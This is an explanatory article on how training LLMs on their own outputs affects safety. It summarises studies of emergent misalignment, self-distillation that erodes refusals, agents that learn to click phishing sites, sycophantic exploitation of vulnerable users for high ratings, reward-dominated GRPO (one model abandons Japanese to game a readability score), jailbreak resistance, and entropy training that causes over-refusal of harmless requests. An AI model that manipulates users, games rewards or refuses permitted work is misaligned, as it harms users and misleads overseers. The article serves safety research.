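| Environment | Harmful behavior | Correlation of size with harm |
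|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Encouraging an existing problem, such as heavy drinking | −0.84 |
| General advice chatbot | Encouraging a harmful behavior the user hasn't tried | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Echoing the user's politics | +0.72 |

In the therapy environment, Eshuijs and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter base models without prior chat or safety training. Both learned to exploit vulnerable users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Chat models with 7 billion parameters showed little or no exploitation, so size alone doesn't explain the protection. The researchers attribute it to safety training, although chat models differ from base models in other ways too.

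To find out why the direction reversed, the researchers changed the general advice environment step by step. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist alone removed the link between model size and greater harm. Once the prompt also described the user as vulnerable and both kinds of user wrote in the same style, the results came close to those of the therapy environment. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit signs that caution is needed, but they are also better at detecting from a user's tone that approval will earn a high rating. So a model that is well protected in one setting can still be easy to corrupt in another.

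Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that this protection is absent when training data come from outside the model's own samples. They did not test this, since they trained only on the models' own samples, but it is plausible because written examples can contain harmful answers that the model would never produce.

Their comparison with an earlier experiment also suggests that a strict filter can weaken the protection even when the model writes all the data. The earlier researchers sampled one answer to each of 160 prompts and trained on the ten that scored highest and the ten that scored lowest. If 1% of answers are harmful, a pool of 160 has about an 80% chance of containing at least one. A harmful answer that scored in the top ten would be one of only 20 training examples. Self-filtering that keeps a small top fraction of a large pool carries the same risk.

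### Safety training and a reward for wrong answers

Researchers at OpenAI found a similar difference between models with and without safety training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for writing insecure programs or giving bad advice about health, law or car maintenance, depending on the run. The model also began to give malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. This effect was substantially stronger in a "helpful-only" version of o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained without safety data.

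Safety training made no such difference when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on written examples of bad advice. The ordinary and helpful-only versions became misaligned to a similar degree. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more when the model learns from its own samples. This fits the argument that narrowing protects safe behavior, but the two comparisons used different models as well as different training methods.

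Neither team narrowed a model through self-filtering. Their results suggest that safety training can make a model harder to corrupt, but they don't show that losing variety in general has this effect. A filter for correct answers would offer similar protection only if it also made harmful answers rarer. It could make them more common if harmful answers were correct more often than harmless ones.

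### When training on safe answers makes a model unsafe

The premise that training reinforces only sampled behavior can be false for self-distillation. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) started with two safe models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, and 20 harmful requests that both models refused or answered safely. In each step, a copy of the current model saw a request with a harmless cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls." The current model learned to match the copy's token probabilities without seeing the cue, and the updated model was then copied for the next step.

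Both models gradually began complying with harmful requests, including requests outside the training set. When the copy with the cue "Excellent" wrote the training answers, compliance on a benchmark of 440 harmful requests rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. When the model without the cue wrote the answers, compliance still reached 47–57% with "Excellent," and 73% for Qwen3 with "I like Owls." Feedback from a simulated user who praised the model's refusals had a similar but generally milder effect.

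A possible explanation is that the copy assigns a probability to every possible next token, so training can make a token more likely even if no sampled answer contains it. Suppose a model begins a compliant answer to a harmful request 0.1% of the time, and each round doubles the odds of doing so. After ten rounds, about half of the answers would begin that way, even though the first rounds might contain only refusals. The researchers found that the trained model differed from the original mostly in the first few tokens of an answer. They present this explanation as a hypothesis. Neither cue increased compliance when they added it to the original models' prompts.

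The figures describe something close to the worst point of each run, because the researchers reported the training stage at which harm was highest on a separate set of questions, after excluding models whose answers were often nonsense. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not make the models unsafe, although harmless prompts selected to have this effect did. The cue "Do not help with my request" didn't cause the problem either. But the effect grew with model size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so it may not be confined to weak models.

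Self-training on ordinary tasks can also reduce safety. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that every model they tested became less safe after learning from programming or planning tasks it had generated itself. They repeated one method for 200 steps, testing safety every ten, and safety declined gradually throughout. An agent that learned to use a computer by generating its own series of tasks stopped refusing some harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

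Other studies found little or no damage. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers improved reasoning without making models less safe. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems, rewarding each answer that agreed with the majority of the model's own answers. The training mostly left the models' responses to harmful requests unchanged. Training on a model's own outputs therefore does not guarantee safety, and the outcome seems to depend on the tasks and the training method.

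### Uniform harm is protected too

Where narrowing protects safe behavior by making harmful answers too rare for a bad reward to spread, it would protect harmful behavior in the same way. If 999 out of 1,000 answers are harmful, only 0.8% of groups of eight answers contain a safe one, so a good reward would rarely have a safe answer to reinforce.

Khattar and colleagues added harmful requests to the mathematics problems and found that rewarding agreement tended to strengthen whichever response was already dominant. Models that mostly refused usually refused more, and a model that mostly complied could become more compliant. The effect was stronger for refusals, apparently because they end in similar phrases and so easily form a majority, whereas harmful answers vary more.

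The order of training matters because narrowing a model after its developers have established safe behavior could help preserve that behavior, but narrowing it earlier could preserve a fault that nobody has yet noticed.

Developers can still correct a harmful model, but the methods that work don't depend on the model happening to produce safe samples. For example, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fully suppressed emergent misalignment from insecure code by fine-tuning the model on about 200 harmless examples that it hadn't generated.

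In another method, described in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), a model answers a prompt and then learns from the token probabilities it would have produced under a contrasting prompt. The method reduced sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). It can help only if the model is already capable of the better behavior but doesn't show it.

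### Less interference from differences in quality

Another argument is that narrowing can make correction easier. Developers often select for several things at once, such as quality and safety. If answers vary much more in quality than in safety, the best total scores will mostly go to high-quality answers, whether or not they are safe. Narrowing the range of quality could then let differences in safety determine which answers are kept.

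Suppose the filter's score is the sum of a quality score and a safety score that vary independently, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_s. If the next model reproduces the kept answers' full advantage, safety changes in each round by

i · σ_s² / √(σ_s² + σ_q²)

where i is the selection intensity. The fraction is the covariance of safety with the total score, divided by the standard deviation of the total. The table gives the result per unit of intensity.

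| Model | Safety deviation | Quality deviation | Response in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before narrowing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Only quality narrowed | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Both narrowed fivefold | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.045 |

Narrowing only quality doubles the response in safety, while narrowing both traits by the same factor reduces the response by that factor. Narrowing helps only if it removes much more variation in quality than in safety. If the quality deviation falls to 0.2, the safety deviation must stay above 0.28, or 55% of its original value, for safety to respond more than it did before narrowing. Even with no variation in quality, the safety deviation would have to stay above 0.22.

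The benefit can be larger when safety and quality conflict, for instance because a quality score penalizes caveats. If their correlation is −0.6, selection on the original model would lower safety by 0.06. If the standard deviation of quality were first reduced to 0.2 and the correlation stayed the same, selection would raise safety by 0.46.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a matching result for GRPO with very large groups. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, for example, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly follows the reward that varies more.

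The researchers saw this when they trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one case it returned a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model that judged overall quality chose the trained model's translations over the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

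These results support the claim that a more variable score can leave another with little influence on selection. They don't show that earlier self-filtering removes the right variation, and developers can change the score instead of narrowing the model. In the two-trait example, giving safety five times as much weight produces the same safety response as narrowing the model (0.46), but quality improves by 0.37 per unit of intensity instead of 0.07. Reweighting also keeps more variation in quality for later use.

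Another remedy is to divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them. When Ichihara and colleagues did this, the Llama model's accuracy rose slightly to 0.66, its readability rose to 0.69, and the judge preferred its translations 68.8% of the time. *GDPO* (2026) also normalizes the rewards separately, which preserves differences between answers that adding the rewards first can hide. For example, an answer that scores 1 for quality and 0 for safety has the same total as one that scores 0 for quality and 1 for safety.

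Separate normalization also removes the advantage of narrowing quality. Before any narrowing, it would raise the safety response in the example from 0.22 to 0.35. If developers then narrowed quality, the response would stay at 0.35, because normalization would scale the remaining differences in quality back up. If both traits had narrowed fivefold, normalization would raise the response only from 0.045 to 0.07, because rebalancing the scores can't replace the lost variation in safety.

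One reward can dominate a combined reward because of its scale, as well as because the model's answers vary more on what it measures. In a worked example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of three rewards accounted for about 91% of the variance of the combined reward because it used larger numbers. A developer who sees quality dominating safety should therefore check the rewards' scales before concluding that the model's answers vary too much in quality.

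Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, tested a way to reduce interference from a trait that needs little improvement. They normalized each reward separately, then gave less weight to rewards whose average was near the maximum. If answers averaged 95% of the maximum for format and 40% for correctness, the basic version of the rule would give correctness 12 times as much weight. In mathematics experiments with two or three rewards, their method scored higher on correctness than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. They trained once per setting, and the rewards covered correctness, length and format rather than safety.

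The same rule could be dangerous if safety were the trait near its maximum. If a model answered 97% of requests safely, the rule would give the safety reward only 3% of its normal weight, even though the unsafe 3% of answers might include the most serious failures.

### Faults that appear in nearly every answer

Narrowing could also make faults easier to detect. If 90% of answers to a prompt contain a fault, a developer who reads two answers has a 99% chance of seeing it. If only 1% contain it, the developer must read about 300 answers for a 95% chance. The behavior of a uniform model can also be estimated more precisely. With 100 samples, the standard error of an estimated frequency is 5 percentage points for a behavior that occurs half the time, but only 1 point for one that occurs 99% of the time.

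However, when a fault is already common, making it more common helps detection only slightly and greatly weakens selection against it. If a fault appears in half of the answers, five samples have a 97% chance of including it. Raising its frequency to 99% reduces the number of samples needed to one, but the variance available for selecting against it falls from 0.25 to 0.01.

Finding a fault also doesn't give the developer a better answer to select. Suppose a developer reads 16 answers to questions the model can't answer and finds a confident guess in every one. The problem is obvious, but rejection sampling can't select an answer that expresses doubt because there isn't one. Early detection would still help if it led the developer to add outside examples or return to an earlier checkpoint.

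Narrowing can make other faults harder to detect by making them rarer. If the frequency of a fault on some prompts falls from 10% to 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 answers to find it instead of about 30. The model is safer on those prompts, but ten million answers would still include about 10,000 faulty ones.

Uniform answers to tested prompts may be a poor guide to how a model will answer other prompts, which further weakens the claim that a uniform model is predictable. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied three ways to prevent or treat emergent misalignment: mixing harmless data into the harmful training data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterward, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means asking for the bad behavior during training so that the model is less likely to show it when not asked. The resulting models behaved well in standard tests but could still misbehave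 when a prompt resembled the harmful training data or the inoculation prompt.

Developers may be able to search for such prompts more systematically. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were better at bringing back the suppressed behavior when the model's internal activity was closer to its activity under the inoculation prompt. Searching this way requires access to that activity and knowledge of the inoculation prompt, so it would help less with a fault that arose unnoticed during self-filtering.

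A model's present behavior also may not show how it will respond to more training. In the therapy experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues, Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no gap in harm between the two kinds of user. The 4-billion-parameter model showed no increase in harm during the first half of training, then became more harmful than the two smallest models. Most existing safety benchmarks also did not predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy score was a strong predictor in the general advice environment but not in the therapy environment.

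### Rewarding a model for low entropy

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) deliberately used narrowing to make models safer. In *Safety Instincts*, they found that four chat models had lower average token entropy when they refused harmful requests than when they complied. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 0.48 for refusals and 1.16 for compliance. The researchers then sampled four answers per prompt and trained with a form of GRPO that gave higher rewards to lower-entropy answers. The prompts came from a safety dataset, but the training used no labels showing which answers were safe.

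After 30 training steps, all four models resisted jailbreaks more often. The table gives the average share of harmful requests they refused across 20 types of attack.

| Model | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.3 | 99.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 99.9 |

Rewarding high entropy instead of low entropy reduced Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate to 72.1%, while random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%. Scores for mathematics, programming and general reasoning mostly held steady or improved under the low-entropy reward.

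This corrected an existing weakness, since the original models complied with 4% to 17% of the attacks. But these models already refused most harmful requests, and refusal was the response they gave most confidently, so narrowing made an existing majority behavior more consistent. The experiment didn't start with models already narrowed by self-filtering, so it doesn't show that such models are easier to correct.

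With longer training under this method, the models also began to refuse some harmless requests, and their mathematics scores fell. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model raised the refusal rate to 99.7% but lowered the score on a general reasoning benchmark by 5.6 points. The two Qwen models remained more vulnerable to one attack that adapts its prompts to the target, refusing only 71–89% of the requests. All four models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

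Shen and colleagues relied on safe answers having lower entropy than harmful ones, but for some faults the better answers will not have lower entropy. If a model usually guesses confidently and only occasionally admits doubt, for example, the guesses may well have the lower entropy. Rewarding low entropy would then remove the remaining admissions of doubt, which a later correction would need.
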